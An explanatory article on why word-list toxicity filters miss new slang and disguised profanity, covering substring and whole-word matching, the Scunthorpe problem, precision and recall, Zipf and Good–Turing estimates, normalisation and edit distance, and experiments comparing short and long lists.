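# Why word-list toxicity filters miss new slang and disguised profanity, and whether longer lists help

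## How a word-list filter works and how words escape it

A word-list filter is a program that compares messages with a stored list of toxic words and acts on any message that contains one of them. Forums, game companies, social networks and individual website owners have used such filters since the 1990s to keep swearing, slurs and insults out of public text. Researchers usually call the list a lexicon, and programmers call it a blocklist. In this literature, "toxic" covers abusive, hateful and obscene language.

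A word-list filter matches letters without interpreting them, and it lets through whatever it fails to match. Xu and Zhu (2010), in *Filtering Offensive Language in Online Communities using Grammatical Relations*, explicitly treat any word not on the list as inoffensive. They could use this rule because their design assumed a list containing every offensive word. Nobody has such a list, so the rule lets new slang and disguised profanity through.

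### The matching procedure

A word-list filter first splits a message into tokens, the units of text that it compares with the list. If it splits "You IDIOT, go home" at spaces and punctuation, the tokens are "You", "IDIOT", "go" and "home". It then converts them to lower case, so that capitals make no difference, and looks up each one. If the list contains "idiot", the filter finds a match and takes whatever action the operator has chosen. With a suitable index, a lookup takes about as long in a list of 50,000 words as in a list of 50, which is one reason why lengthening a list looks like an easy fix.

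Filters respond to a matched word in different ways. Xu and Zhu describe filters that delete the word, mask some or all of it with asterisks, or replace it with a family-friendly word, and they complain that readers can easily guess what the asterisks hide. According to the *Watched Words Reference Guide* for Discourse, a widely used forum program, an administrator can have the filter refuse the post, cover the word with black blocks, hold the post until a moderator approves it, or publish the post and flag it for review.

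Some filters don't split the message into words. The blogging software WordPress screens readers' comments with a function called *wp_check_comment_disallowed_list*, which searches for each list entry in turn and stops at the first match. It ignores capitalization and searches the comment as well as the commenter's name, email address, web address, IP address and browser identifier. It also searches a copy of the comment with formatting tags removed, so that invisible markup in the middle of a word does not hide the word.

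### Whole words and substrings

The WordPress function matches substrings, so it finds an entry even inside a longer word. WordPress warned users on an older settings page that the entry "press" would match "WordPress". The chat platform Discord matches only whole words by default, so the entry "Test Filter" catches "test filter" but not "testfilter" or "test". Moderators can loosen the match by adding an asterisk. In Discord's examples, "\*cat" catches "bobcat" and "\*ana\*" catches "bananas".

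Whole-word matching on "idiot" misses "idiots" unless the list also includes the plural. Substring matching catches the plural and any compound built on the word, but it also finds short entries inside many innocent words. On the Discourse support forum, a user reported that the program missed a watched word when it stood directly between two Chinese characters, since Chinese does not put spaces between words. Another user replied that this was not a bug, because if the program ignored spaces, a forum watching for "ass" would stop every post about a "passkey".

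*Taboo toponymy*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, calls substring searching "much more dangerously" prone to trouble than whole-word searching. Its example is Scunthorpe, the town in the north of England that gave the problem its name. Letters two to five of "Scunthorpe" spell an obscenity, and when the internet provider AOL entered the British market in 1996, its sign-up system would not accept the town. According to Smith (2016), in *What Made Scunthorpe Famous*, customer support told one resident that AOL now called the town "Sconthorpe". A spokeswoman told the local newspaper that AOL had "renamed the town in order not to cause offense" while technicians worked on removing the block.

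In the RISKS Digest (1996), a mailing list about computer failures, one reader pointed out that the new spelling exchanged an English vulgarity for its French equivalent, and another that the first two letters of "America" mean the same thing in Turkish. Programmers still speak of the Scunthorpe problem. Smith reports that in 2016 a band could post on Facebook about its Scunthorpe show but could not pay to promote the post. Whole-word matching would have let the town's name through, because no list contains "scunthorpe" as a token. Even with whole-word matching, though, longer lists also block innocent text, because some of their entries have innocent meanings.

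### Three kinds of miss

However a filter matches words, it lets an abusive message through if nothing in the message matches an entry on its list. Three kinds of words escape: new words, known words with altered spellings, and ordinary words that people have repurposed as insults. A list can do more about some of these than others.

A word-list filter can flag a new word only after someone has noticed it and added it to the list. One example is "thot", a slang insult for a woman whom the speaker considers promiscuous, which no spelling rule can link to an older insult. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini, 2025) examined a sample of 76,378 Twitter posts from 2021 and 2022 and found "thot" among the recent insults in posts that an automated detection service had missed. A filter also misses older words, such as "halfwit", if the compilers forgot to list them. The detector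 that Ali and colleagues built, which combined a word list with a trained language model, missed a post about "xenophobes and halfwits". They attributed the miss to the absence of both words from their list.

Altered spelling, which researchers also call obfuscation, changes the form of a known word but leaves it readable, as in "id1ot" or "nas.ty". A filter that splits text at punctuation turns "nas.ty" into the tokens "nas" and "ty" and finds neither on its list. Unlike "thot", these spellings disguise words that are already on the list, so a filter can try to recover them. One method is normalisation, which converts variant spellings to a standard form before matching, for example by removing the full stop or replacing the digit with a letter. Another is to accept near matches by edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one word into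 another. "Id1ot" is one edit from "idiot", but "tasty" and "hasty" are also one edit from "nasty", so a filter that accepts one edit will also flag many ordinary words.

A repurposed word is an ordinary word used with an abusive meaning. Ali and colleagues quote a tweet that calls its readers "salads" as an insult. They also describe a 2016 campaign in which users of the message board 4chan replaced ethnic slurs with the names of technology companies, such as Google and Skype. These words are spelled correctly, so there is nothing to normalise. An operator can add "salads" to the list, but the filter will then also flag recipes that contain the word, because it compares only spelling and the insult depends on how the word is used.

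Only altered spellings can, even in principle, lead a program back to a word already on its list. But some altered spellings are also ordinary words. "Ducking", which Ali and colleagues mention as a common stand-in for a stronger word, is one letter away from a listed profanity and is also an ordinary English verb. A near-match rule would catch the stand-in, but it would also flag literal uses such as "ducking under a branch".

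### Unlisted and out-of-vocabulary words

An unlisted word is one that someone uses abusively but that the filter's word list does not contain. The words "thot", "halfwits" and "salads" have each been unlisted for some filter. "Unlisted" is easy to confuse with "out-of-vocabulary", a machine learning term for a word that did not appear in a model's training data and that the model has no entry for.

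Zhou illustrates the second gap in *Building a Better Profanity Detection Library with scikit-learn* with a model that represents a sentence by counting its words and knows only "the", "cat", "sat" and "hat". "The cat sat in the hat" becomes the counts 2, 1, 1 and 1, plus a fifth count of 1 for the unknown word "in". Any other unknown word would be added to the same fifth count, so the model could not distinguish an unknown slur from "in". Zhou's own detector was trained on hand-labelled tweets and Wikipedia comments, and it kept no entry for words found in fewer than one in 10,000 of them. Zhou concedes that it is poor at recognizing less common spellings of profanities because they appear too seldom in the training data.

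A word can be missing from a filter's list but present in a trained model's vocabulary, or the reverse. "Salads" is not listed as an insult, but any model trained on ordinary English has an entry for it, which reflects its meaning as food. "Halfwits" was missing from the word list of Ali and colleagues, but the detection service they used for comparison, which runs on a trained model, flagged the post. Conversely, a slur may be on a list but too rare to appear in a model's training data. Models that score parts of words rarely encounter a string they have no entry for, but the parts may carry little of the word's meaning.

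### Measuring what a filter catches

Researchers score filters against messages that people have already labelled as toxic or harmless. Take 100 invented messages, 20 of them toxic, and a filter that flags 15:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Harmless | 3 | 77 | 80 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

If 20 of 100 messages are toxic and a filter flags 15, of which 12 are toxic, its recall is 60% and its precision is 80%. Recall is the share of toxic messages that the filter flags (12 of 20), and precision is the share of flagged messages that are toxic (12 of 15). Missing slang lowers recall, while wrongly blocking the town name Scunthorpe lowers precision. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, twice their product divided by their sum, which is 0.69 here. Accuracy, the share of all messages that the filter gets right, is 89%, but this makes the filter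 look better than it is, because a filter that never flagged anything would score 80%.

If the operator lengthens the list and the new entries catch three more toxic messages and seven more harmless ones, recall rises to 75%, but precision falls to 60% and F1 to 0.67. Whether the longer list is better depends on how bad a missed toxic message is for the operator compared with a wrongly blocked harmless one. F1 can't answer this because it weights precision and recall equally.

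### The lists themselves

Published lists vary greatly in length. Ali and colleagues tabulate six well-known ones, which they say were made by non-profit organisations and academic researchers. In about 2018, Zhou looked for ready-made profanity detectors in the programming language Python and examined three software libraries, each of which only checked text against a short list.

| Word list | Entries |
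|---|---|
| HurtLex | 11,008 |
| Lexicon of Abusive Words | 1,650 |
| Hatebase | 1,565 |
| Google Profanity Words | 958 |
| Corpus for Harassment | 737 |
| Google Code Archive | 458 |
| profanityfilter (Python library) | 418 |
| better-profanity (Python library) | 140 |
| profanity (Python library) | 32 |

Xu and Zhu had five students go through 11,670 YouTube comments collected over three days in September 2009, which contained 368 different offensive words. A list of 32 whole words could have covered fewer than a tenth of those words. It might still have caught a much larger share of the offensive comments, since some swear words are much more common than others.

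Long lists also have fewer useful entries than their size suggests. Ali and colleagues started with six lists containing a combined 16,376 entries. After they removed non-English words, repeated entries and words with mostly harmless uses, 749 were left, less than 5% of the total. Hatebase, for instance, lists "India" as a slur. Short lists include questionable words too. Zhou objects that better-profanity includes "suck", and doubts that every sentence containing it is profane.

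Companies, regulators and individual programmers compile lists, as academics and charities do. IFTAS, an organisation that supports moderators of independent social networks, points them to lists from the stock-photo company Shutterstock (in more than 25 languages), the social network Bluesky and the programmer Darius Kazemi, and to a guide from Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator, on public attitudes to offensive language on television and radio. A regulator gauging what offends television viewers will list different words from a company cleaning up photo searches, and neither had a particular forum's slang in mind. IFTAS warns about substrings, about people who quote a slur to describe what happened to them, and about groups that have reclaimed a slur.

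Word lists are still in everyday use, mostly as a tool that platforms give to people who run a channel or community. YouTube creators can block chosen words in comments, live chat and community posts (*Manage your channel's moderation settings*). Streamers on Twitch can block some terms and permit others. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) describes that blocklist as an addition to the site's machine-learning filter. In games, Roblox has also moved its chat filter to trained models (Roblox, 2026). AccelByte's *Profanity filter*, documentation for game developers updated in March 2026, describes a profanity database used to check only players' display names.

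These tools limit how long a word list can be. Discord caps each custom rule at 1,000 terms, and Discourse, whose guide was last edited in May 2026, allows 2,000 words for each type of action. HurtLex is too long for either limit. Discord also supplies ready-made English lists of insults and slurs, sexual terms and severe profanity, to which moderators can add exceptions. Discord says it will keep refining these lists as language changes, but it does not publish them, because people could use them to work out what the filter misses. Outsiders can therefore judge the lists only by sending messages and seeing which ones the filter blocks.

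## What counting arguments say about the reach of a list

A word-list filter that compares whole words flags a message if and only if at least one of its tokens is in the list, L. One limit on the filter follows from this rule alone. Other limits depend on how often people use each word, so the arguments for them are only as reliable as the data on word frequency.

### The ceiling on recall

Under this rule, the filter can flag a toxic message only if it contains a token in L, so recall cannot exceed the share of toxic messages that contain one. If 600 out of 1,000 toxic messages do, recall is at most 60%. Adding a word raises this maximum only if some toxic messages contain that word and no word already listed. For example, adding "pathetic" doesn't help catch "you pathetic idiot" if "idiot" is already on the list.

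An operator could raise the ceiling on recall to nearly 100% by listing "the" and "you", but the filter would then flag almost everything, and its precision would drop to roughly the share of messages that are toxic. The ceiling that matters is for a list of mostly abusive words. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, measured it on six collections of posts that people had labelled as abusive or not, by counting the abusive posts that contained at least one word from an existing list of abusive words.

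| Source of the posts | Sampling | Abusive posts with a listed word |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | random, then boosted | 76.9% |
| Twitter (Founta collection) | random, then boosted | 75.9% |
| Various sites (Razavi collection) | random, then boosted | 64.7% |
| Various sites (Warner collection) | biased | 51.3% |
| Twitter (Waseem collection) | biased | 44.4% |
| Facebook | biased | 32.7% |

The same list could catch at most 77% of the abusive posts in one collection and 33% in another, so its reach depends heavily on how people in a given place abuse each other. For the "boosted" collections, the compilers started from a random sample and added posts likely to be abusive. For the biased collections, they chose search terms or pages that tend to attract abuse. The boosted figures are probably closer to those for ordinary traffic. Wiegand and colleagues caution that all six figures understate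 the amount of openly abusive language because their list lacks some abusive words.

A longer list would raise these figures, but some abuse contains no word worth listing. Lopez Long, O'Neil and Kübler (2021), in *On the Interaction between Annotation Quality and Classifier Performance*, re-examined comments that paid volunteers had labelled as abusive and confirmed 1,581 as abusive. They classed 402 of these, about a quarter, as implicit abuse, which works through stereotypes or insinuation, such as "Trump loves his uneducated voters. It sounds like you know a few yourself." Listing "uneducated" would block many discussions of schooling. If no implicit comment contained a listable word, a complete list of abusive words would catch at most 75% of this sample. The real limit could be lower, since the explicit group also includes threats and personal attacks, which people can write in ordinary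 words.

### Diminishing returns from rare words

A few words account for most of the abuse that uses abusive words. Zipf's law describes this pattern for language in general. A word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1/rank, where the most common word has rank 1, so the second word is about half as common as the first, and the hundredth is about a hundredth as common.

Suppose that a community has 10,000 abusive words whose frequencies follow this rule, and that the operator lists the most common ones first. The top k words then account for a share of all abusive uses equal to

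(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10,000).

The bottom sum is 9.79. For k = 100 the top sum is 5.19, so 100 words cover 53% of uses. For k = 1,000 it is 7.49, so 1,000 words cover 76%. Making the list ten times longer adds about 23 percentage points each time. The thousandth word accounts for 0.01% of uses, so on a forum with 10,000 abusive uses a month, that entry would match about once on average.

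These are shares of word uses, and a message may contain more than one abusive word. If a list covers a share c of uses and a message contains m independently chosen abusive words, the filter catches the message with probability 1 − (1 − c)^m. A list that covers 53% of uses would catch 53% of messages with one abusive word and 78% of those with two. Real insults tend to come in familiar combinations, so the gain from a second word may be smaller.

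The result is sensitive to how steeply frequencies fall. *The Evolution of Language in Social Media Comments* (2024) fits Zipf's law to the combined comments of each active user and finds exponents centred on about 0.7, which means that frequency falls as 1/rank^0.7. If abusive words followed that flatter curve, short lists would do much worse and long ones would add more:

| Words listed, out of 10,000 | Uses covered, exponent 1 | Uses covered, exponent 0.7 |
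|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 8% |
| 100 | 53% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 47% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

But those exponents describe everything a user writes, not just the insults. There is less evidence on offensive words in particular. Piantadosi (2014), in *Zipf's word frequency law in natural language*, plotted several taboo words for sex and several for faeces in a collection of American English and found a roughly Zipfian curve for each group. The groups are small, though, so they provide little evidence about the thousandth most common insult. The general pattern does seem to hold in an unusual setting, since *Shedding New Light on the Language of the Dark Web* (2022) reports no significant difference in word-frequency distribution between hidden sites and the ordinary web.

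Swearing on Twitter is much more concentrated in the top few words than the 1/rank rule predicts. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Cursing in English on Twitter*, analysed about 51 million tweets. Motherboard quotes their finding that seven words made up 90.55% of the curse-word uses they counted. According to Time, they searched for a fixed set of 788 words, including disguised forms, and the most common word alone made up nearly 35% of uses. If the 788 words followed the 1/rank rule exactly, the top seven would cover only 36% and the top word 14%. On these figures, a very short list would match most swearing on Twitter, and the other 781 words together would add less than ten percentage points. However, the researchers could count only the words they searched for, so their total leaves out any slang missing from their set. They also counted swearing in general, much of which is not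 abusive.

Zipf's law is a rule of thumb. Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf’s Law in English Texts*, tested three versions of it on more than 30,000 texts, and the best version fitted just over 40% of them across the whole range of frequencies. Piantadosi cautions that researchers can't reliably estimate the frequencies of rare words, and those are the words that a longer list adds. He also notes that frequencies change with the topic and setting, so an insult that is rare in English as a whole may be among the most common on one gaming forum. An operator who adds words in order of general frequency may reach that insult very late.

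### Words that the compiler has not yet met

The Zipf calculation assumes that the operator knows all 10,000 words. In practice, someone compiles a list by reading messages, and can use the same messages to estimate how much is still missing. I. J. Good published a method for this, the Good–Turing estimate, in 1953, drawing on his wartime work with Alan Turing. The chance that the next token is a new word roughly equals the share of tokens so far that are words seen exactly once. *Cardinality Estimation Meets Good-Turing* (2015) gives the example that if a tenth of a sample is items that appear only once, then about a tenth of the stream it came from is items that the sample lacks.

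If we remove one token at random from the sample, its word will be absent from the rest only when that word occurred once. The proportion of tokens whose word occurs only once therefore estimates how often one more token would be a new word.

*Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) adapts the estimate to cases where only some items are of interest. For abuse, the estimated chance that the next token is an unseen abusive word is the number of abusive words seen once divided by the total number of tokens. Suppose a moderator reads 100,000 tokens and finds 500 abusive uses, including 60 words that occur only once. The chance that the next token is a new abusive word is then about 60 in 100,000. Since about 500 in 100,000 tokens are abusive, a list of every abusive word the moderator found would still miss about 60 in 500 further abusive uses, or 12%.

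The estimate assumes that tokens are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Under that assumption, a bound quoted in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) implies that, with 500 draws, the missing share has less than a 1% chance of being ten or more percentage points above its expected value.

Slang breaks the assumption in two ways. First, people repeat each other, so a rare insult may turn up five times in one argument and nowhere else. It then no longer counts as a word seen once, so the estimate is too low for other conversations. *Just Wing It* (2024), which deals with sequences where each item depends on the one before, cites work on when Good–Turing still works for such data. Second, people coin new words. Meeting those conditions doesn't help with a word that someone coins next month, because the moderator's sample can only indicate how many existing words the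 list lacks.

A third regularity, Heaps' law, is that the number of different words in a text rises as a power of the total number of words, with an exponent between 0 and 1. Vocabulary therefore grows more slowly than the text, but it keeps growing. *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) derives Heaps' law from Zipf's law under mild assumptions.

Gerlach and Altmann (2012), in *Stochastic model for the vocabulary growth in natural languages*, examined more than 100 billion words from Google's collection of scanned books. In English, word frequency fell as 1/rank down to about rank 7,900 and as 1/rank^1.77 beyond that. For large collections, this gives a Heaps exponent of 1/1.77, or about 0.56, so ten times as much text contains about 3.7 times as many different words. They counted over four million different English words and saw no sign that new ones would stop appearing.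 When they simulated vocabularies of various sizes up to 100 times larger, the differences between the growth curves were smaller than the fluctuations in the real data.

Other studies do find that vocabulary growth slows. *Verifying Heaps' law using Google Books Ngram data* (2016) concludes that the law holds for small texts and short historical periods, but that growth levels off in very large collections. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) cites an analysis of texts of up to about a billion words, in which vocabulary grew more slowly than the text in every language and the growth exponent never increased. This dispute matters little for a word list, because the levelling-off appears in very large collections of printed books, while Discord allows 1,000 terms per custom rule.

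A more serious objection is that Heaps' law counts every kind of word. Many new words are names, technical terms and inflected forms, so we can't infer from the total how quickly insults accumulate. Common vocabulary also changes slowly. Gerlach and Altmann estimate that about 30 English words a year drop out of a core of nearly 8,000. If common swear words last as long as other common words, the most common entries on a word list will stay useful for decades, and most of the upkeep will go into entries that rarely match anything.

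Even a very long automatically compiled list has gaps. Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020), in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, took the 50,000 tokens most strongly associated with toxicity in 1.78 million labelled comments and still found that some obviously toxic words were missing.

### Counting altered spellings

Altered spellings multiply the number of entries that an exact-match list needs. Suppose that "idiot" stays readable with any of four forms of each "i", two of "d", three of "o" and two of "t", counting the letter itself and characters that look like it. The writer can choose each form separately, so the word has 4 × 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 192 spellings, 191 of them altered. Five words with as many spellings would take up 960 of the 1,000 terms that Discord allows.

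Separators and repeated letters add many more. If each of the four gaps between letters can hold a full stop or nothing, there are 2⁴ = 16 patterns and 192 × 16 = 3,072 spellings. If each letter can also appear once, twice or three times, each of these spellings has 3⁵ = 243 versions, which makes about 746,000 in all. With no limit on repetition, the number is infinite. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) point out that repeating a letter is enough to make a new variant, and doubt that anyone could generate them all systematically.

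This arithmetic counts possible spellings but doesn't measure how often people use them. If 98% of uses have the normal spelling, the other 746,000 spellings together account for 2%, and adding them to the list would help very little. The proportions could be very different if users have learned that the filter blocks the normal spelling. The earlier arguments from Zipf's law and Heaps' law have the same limitation. They describe how words are distributed in general, but finding the share of toxic messages that depend on a rare or altered word requires counts of real messages.

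The number of variants found in real text is large, but far below the theoretical maximum. Monash Lens' *201 ways to say ‘f\*ck’* reports that linguists found 597 forms of swear words in 1.7 billion words of web text from 20 English-speaking regions, and that 201 of these were forms of a single word. The 597 include standard words and acronyms as well as creative spellings. The text came from news articles, organisations' websites and blogs, not social media, where writers have more reason to disguise a word.

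### Normalisation and edit distance

Normalisation can convert all 192 spellings of "idiot" to one, so a single list entry covers them if the filter's replacement table contains all the forms in the example. A normalising filter can replace look-alike characters, delete punctuation inside a word, remove accents and shorten long runs of a letter. If a form is missing from the table, the operator adds one line to the table instead of dozens of entries to the list.

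Each conversion can also make the filter mishandle harmless text. The digit 1 resembles both "i" and "l", so the filter must choose one or try both. If it shortened every run of repeated letters to a single letter, in both the list and the messages, the entry "ass" would become "as" and match one of the most common words in English. Kurita and colleagues avoided this by shortening only runs of more than three, which turned "stupiiiiddddd" into "stupid" but left "iidiot" unchanged. Deleting spaces would help the filter catch spaced-out spellings, but it would then have to search for substrings, which would bring back the Scunthorpe problem.

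A program can compute edit distance without a table of look-alikes. It fills in a grid with one word along the top and the other down the side. Each cell holds the smallest number of edits that turn the opening letters of one word, up to that cell, into the opening letters of the other. To fill a cell, the program takes the lowest of three values: the cell to the left plus one, the cell above plus one, and the cell diagonally up and to the left, plus one if the two letters differ. The bottom right cell holds the distance between the whole words.

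A limit of one edit accepts only 11 of the 192 spellings of "idiot", the normal one and the ten that change a single letter. A limit of two accepts 49. But a limit of one also accepts 281 strings other than "idiot" that use only the 26 letters, and a limit of two accepts "riot".

Sood, Antin and Churchill (2012), in *Using Crowdsourcing to Improve Profanity Detection*, therefore varied the limit with the token's length. Their program first looked for an exact match, then compared each remaining token with every listed word. It flagged a token if its distance from a listed word equalled the number of punctuation marks in the token or fell below the limit. A pilot run flagged ordinary words such as "shirt" and names such as "Mike", so they exempted any token that appeared in an English dictionary or a list of first names. The finished step raised one list's recall by five percentage points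 in their test.

The dictionary check stops the filter from flagging "shirt", but it also lets through disguises that are ordinary words, such as "ducking". Only context can distinguish the disguised use from the ordinary one, as Kurita and colleagues point out about "duck".

Another way to group variants is by sound. Soundex, an old method for indexing surnames, keeps a word's first letter, drops the other vowels and converts consonants to digits, so "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. Le and colleagues extended it to recognise look-alike characters and keep more of the opening letters. They accepted a variant only if it had the same code as the original and was within a set edit distance of it. "Dirrrty", for example, has the same code as "dirty" and is two edits away. For the word "president", looser settings found more genuine variants but also more unrelated words.

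None of these methods can detect a new word, because they can only match text to entries already on the list. Normalisation leaves "thot" unchanged. Both "thot" and "pilot" are three edits from "idiot", so an edit limit loose enough to catch the first would also flag the second, making the filter useless.

### How trained models represent an unknown token

A trained model can sometimes flag a message whose abusive word isn't in its vocabulary, because it also scores the other words. The simplest kind, a bag-of-words model, counts words as in Zhou's example. It stores a weight for each word in its vocabulary and flags a message if the weights of the message's words add up to a high enough total. An out-of-vocabulary word has no weight of its own, so in the usual design it adds nothing. The message "you worthless thot" may still score highly because of "worthless", but "what a thot" probably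 won't. Similarly, if the model has a weight for "idiot" but not for "id1ot", the altered spelling adds nothing.

Subword models avoid empty entries by breaking words into pieces, which in fastText are short overlapping strings of letters. With three-character strings and brackets marking the word's beginning and end, "idiot" becomes "<id", "idi", "dio", "iot" and "ot>". Changing the middle letter to a digit keeps only the first and last strings and removes the other three, including the most distinctive ones. Kurita and colleagues note that the same small change, such as swapping two letters, alters the pieces of different words in quite different ways, so a model can't learn one general correction for it.

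Some other models can represent any string, even an unfamiliar one. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, divides an unfamiliar word into fragments from a fixed set. ELMo, from the same year, builds its representation from individual characters. But if a model splits "thot" into "th" and "ot", those fragments also occur in hundreds of harmless words. When Kurita and colleagues altered toxic words and added harmless text, their bag-of-words model lost more than half its recall. Their models built on fastText, ELMo and BERT lost less, but still a third or more.

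BERT and ELMo also use the words around the unknown one, which can make up for some of the lost meaning. Kurita and colleagues used this context when they trained a model to predict the original word from its altered spelling and its neighbours. They had the right answers for training because they had made the alterations themselves. Slang coined after the training data was collected has no original word to restore, so the model can use only the rest of the message.

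## Experiments comparing shorter and longer lists on ordinary comments

Several groups of researchers have measured how much toxic text different lists catch by running them over hand-labelled comments. In all of these experiments, people had written the comments before the researchers chose a list, so the results show how lists perform before anyone adapts to them. Some writers had still disguised their swear words, perhaps to get past their own site's filter.

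### Two shared lists on a news site

Sood and colleagues ran the most direct early test, on comments from a medium-sized social news site, where members post and discuss links. They drew 6,500 comments at random from the 1.66 million posted between March and May 2010. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to say whether each comment contained anything they considered profanity, including disguised forms such as "@ss". At least three workers judged each comment. The researchers mixed in questions with known answers, discarded the work of anyone who got several wrong, and dropped the 2.2% of comments on which workers disagreed too much. Of the remaining 6,354 comments, 9.4%, or about 597, were profane.

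Random sampling matters here because a collection made by searching for swear words would make any list containing those words look more effective than it is. *SOLID* (2020), a large collection of tweets for research on offensive language, avoids this problem by instead searching for the most common English words, such as "the" and "of". It uses a list of just 22 curse words as a baseline.

Sood and colleagues tested two lists. The first came from phorum.com, and forum operators commonly shared such lists. The second came from noswearing.com, where members of the public contribute swear words and their meanings, so it contained more slang. The researchers call the second list more extensive but don't give the length of either. They also tried two ways of matching more words without adding entries to a list: stemming, which strips word endings so that "idiots" matches "idiot", and their edit-distance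 check.

The last two columns below are approximate counts, worked out from the published recall and precision.

| Method | Recall | Precision | Profane comments found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phorum.com | 20% | 64% | 119 | 67 |
| phorum.com with stemming | 23% | 63% | 137 | 81 |
| noswearing.com | 37% | 56% | 221 | 174 |
| noswearing.com with stemming | 40% | 53% | 239 | 212 |
| noswearing.com with edit distance | 42% | 55% | 251 | 205 |
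| Both lists | 39% | 52% | 233 | 215 |
| Both lists with stemming | 41% | 49% | 245 | 255 |

Replacing the phorum.com list with the noswearing.com list would have caught about 100 more profane comments, but it would also have produced slightly more than 100 extra false alarms. Recall nearly doubled, so a better list can help.

Using both lists together added much less. The noswearing.com list had already caught roughly 107 of the 119 profane comments that the phorum.com list could find, so adding phorum.com caught only about 12 more and brought about 41 more false alarms. Adding edit distance worked better, catching about 30 more profane comments with about 32 more false alarms. Stemming fell in between, with 18 more profane comments and 38 more false alarms.

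These counts are rough because the published figures have only two decimal places. The 12 extra comments could be 6 to 18, and the 30 could be 24 to 36. Even so, edit distance found more extra comments than the second list did.

The best of these methods still missed 58% of the profane comments, or about 346. Sood and colleagues did not sort the missed comments by cause, so we don't know how many contained new slang and how many contained disguised words. Nearly half of the comments the method flagged were false alarms. Some of these probably reflect differences of opinion, since a list can include mild words that most readers don't consider profane. The researchers complain that a shared list applies one definition of profanity to every community.

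Every method in the table had an accuracy of 90% or 91%, about the same as a filter that never flags anything, so accuracy alone would not have shown any of this.

### A classifier trained on the same comments

Sood and colleagues also trained a support vector machine, a program that learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each feature of a text. The features were the presence or absence of each word stem and each pair of neighbouring words. The researchers repeatedly trained the program on nine-tenths of the comments and tested it on the remaining tenth.

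The classifier and the noswearing.com list with edit distance both had 42% recall, each finding about 251 profane comments. The classifier had 84% precision, with about 48 false alarms, while the list method had 55%, with about 205.

The two methods mostly found different profane comments, and each missed more than half of those the other found. When the researchers flagged a comment only if both methods flagged it, recall was 20%, or about 119 profane comments. When they flagged a comment if either method did, recall rose to 64% with a precision of 62%, or about 382 profane comments and 234 false alarms.

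Training data is a likely reason for the difference. Each training set contained only about 540 profane comments, probably too few to include many of the rarer swear words on the list. But the classifier could learn local expressions that no one had put on a list.

A second list was again a poor addition. Combining the classifier with noswearing.com gave a recall of 60% and a precision of 65%, if we read the published table correctly. Two of its rows have the same label, and we used the one that fits this combination. Adding phorum.com as well caught about 12 more profane comments but raised about 54 more false alarms, a worse ratio than before.

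Sood and colleagues recommend choosing how to combine the two methods based on what happens to a flagged comment. If the site deletes it automatically, requiring both methods to agree gives a precision of 90%. If a moderator reads it first, accepting a flag from either method finds more than three times as many profane comments. They could not raise recall further, even for sites whose moderators would accept more false alarms.

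The classifier had one advantage over the lists because it was trained on comments from the same site, while the lists had not been adapted to the site. A later experiment on abusive language shows how much this matters.

### Checking words by hand

Adding unchecked words to a list causes false alarms, so one remedy is to have people check each word. Wang and colleagues cite noswearing.com and several other public lists, and according to Time they chose the words for their Twitter count carefully. They found that 1.15% of the words in tweets were swear words, about twice the usual rate in studies of conversation. Because that figure only counts matches, it doesn't measure their list's recall or precision.

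Kwon and Gruzd (2017), in *Interpersonal Swearing Dictionary*, describe a more laborious procedure. They started from public lists and added swear words and abbreviations, such as "wtf", that their team found by reading more than 60,000 Twitter messages. The people classifying these additions agreed 92% of the time. This is good evidence that they applied a consistent standard, but they could still have overlooked other words.

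Letting users add words to the list spreads the work. Squire and Gazda (2015) point out in *FLOSS as a Source for Profanity and Insults* that users make the list more complete because they know the current slang and its variants, but they can also add harmless words, which the filter will then flag.

Squire and Gazda also show that a word list from one setting can fit another badly. They searched 1.9 million messages on the Linux developers' mailing list, starting with the seven words at issue in a 1978 US Supreme Court case about indecent broadcasting. They dropped four of the words because they were so rare on the mailing list. The most common of the remaining three, counted with its variants, appeared in 3,607 messages, while "crap" appeared in 14,626 and "hell" in 11,409. The seven-word list would have been little use to an operator who wanted to stop mild swearing, though it might have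 satisfied one who cared only about the strongest words.

In *Inducing a Lexicon of Abusive Words*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and colleagues (2018) tested whether checking words is worth more than adding them, which none of the evidence above does. They took 1,500 negative nouns, verbs and adjectives from an existing list of opinion words and added 150 abusive words that were common in other lists. Five native English speakers judged each of the 1,650 words. The researchers classed a word as abusive only if at least four of the five did, which left 551 abusive words.

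Ali and colleagues give the size of the "Lexicon of Abusive Words" as 1,650, which is the number of candidate words before the judges voted. If they used all 1,650, two-thirds of the words they took from it were ones the judges had not accepted as abusive.

Wiegand and colleagues compared their 551 words with three existing lists: 430 single words from Hatebase, 1,609 words that the online dictionary Wiktionary labels as derogatory, and 1,746 words that Razavi and colleagues compiled by hand. They also made two longer lists automatically, each with 2,989 words. They used four collections of labelled posts, from Wikipedia, Twitter, the discussion system Usenet and a mixture of websites. They trained a simple classifier on one collection and tested it on another, which gave twelve runs for each list.

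The scores below are averages of their results. F1 here is the mean of the F1 scores for abusive posts and harmless posts, so a program that never flagged anything would still score about 44.

| List | Words | Mean F1, all 12 runs | Mean F1, leaving out training on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase | 430 | 45 | 46 |
| Wiktionary's derogatory words | 1,609 | 48 | 50 |
| Razavi's list | 1,746 | 54 | 57 |
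| Hand-checked list | 551 | 58 | 63 |
| Grown by word similarity | 2,989 | 63 | 64 |
| Grown with additional clues | 2,989 | 67 | 68 |

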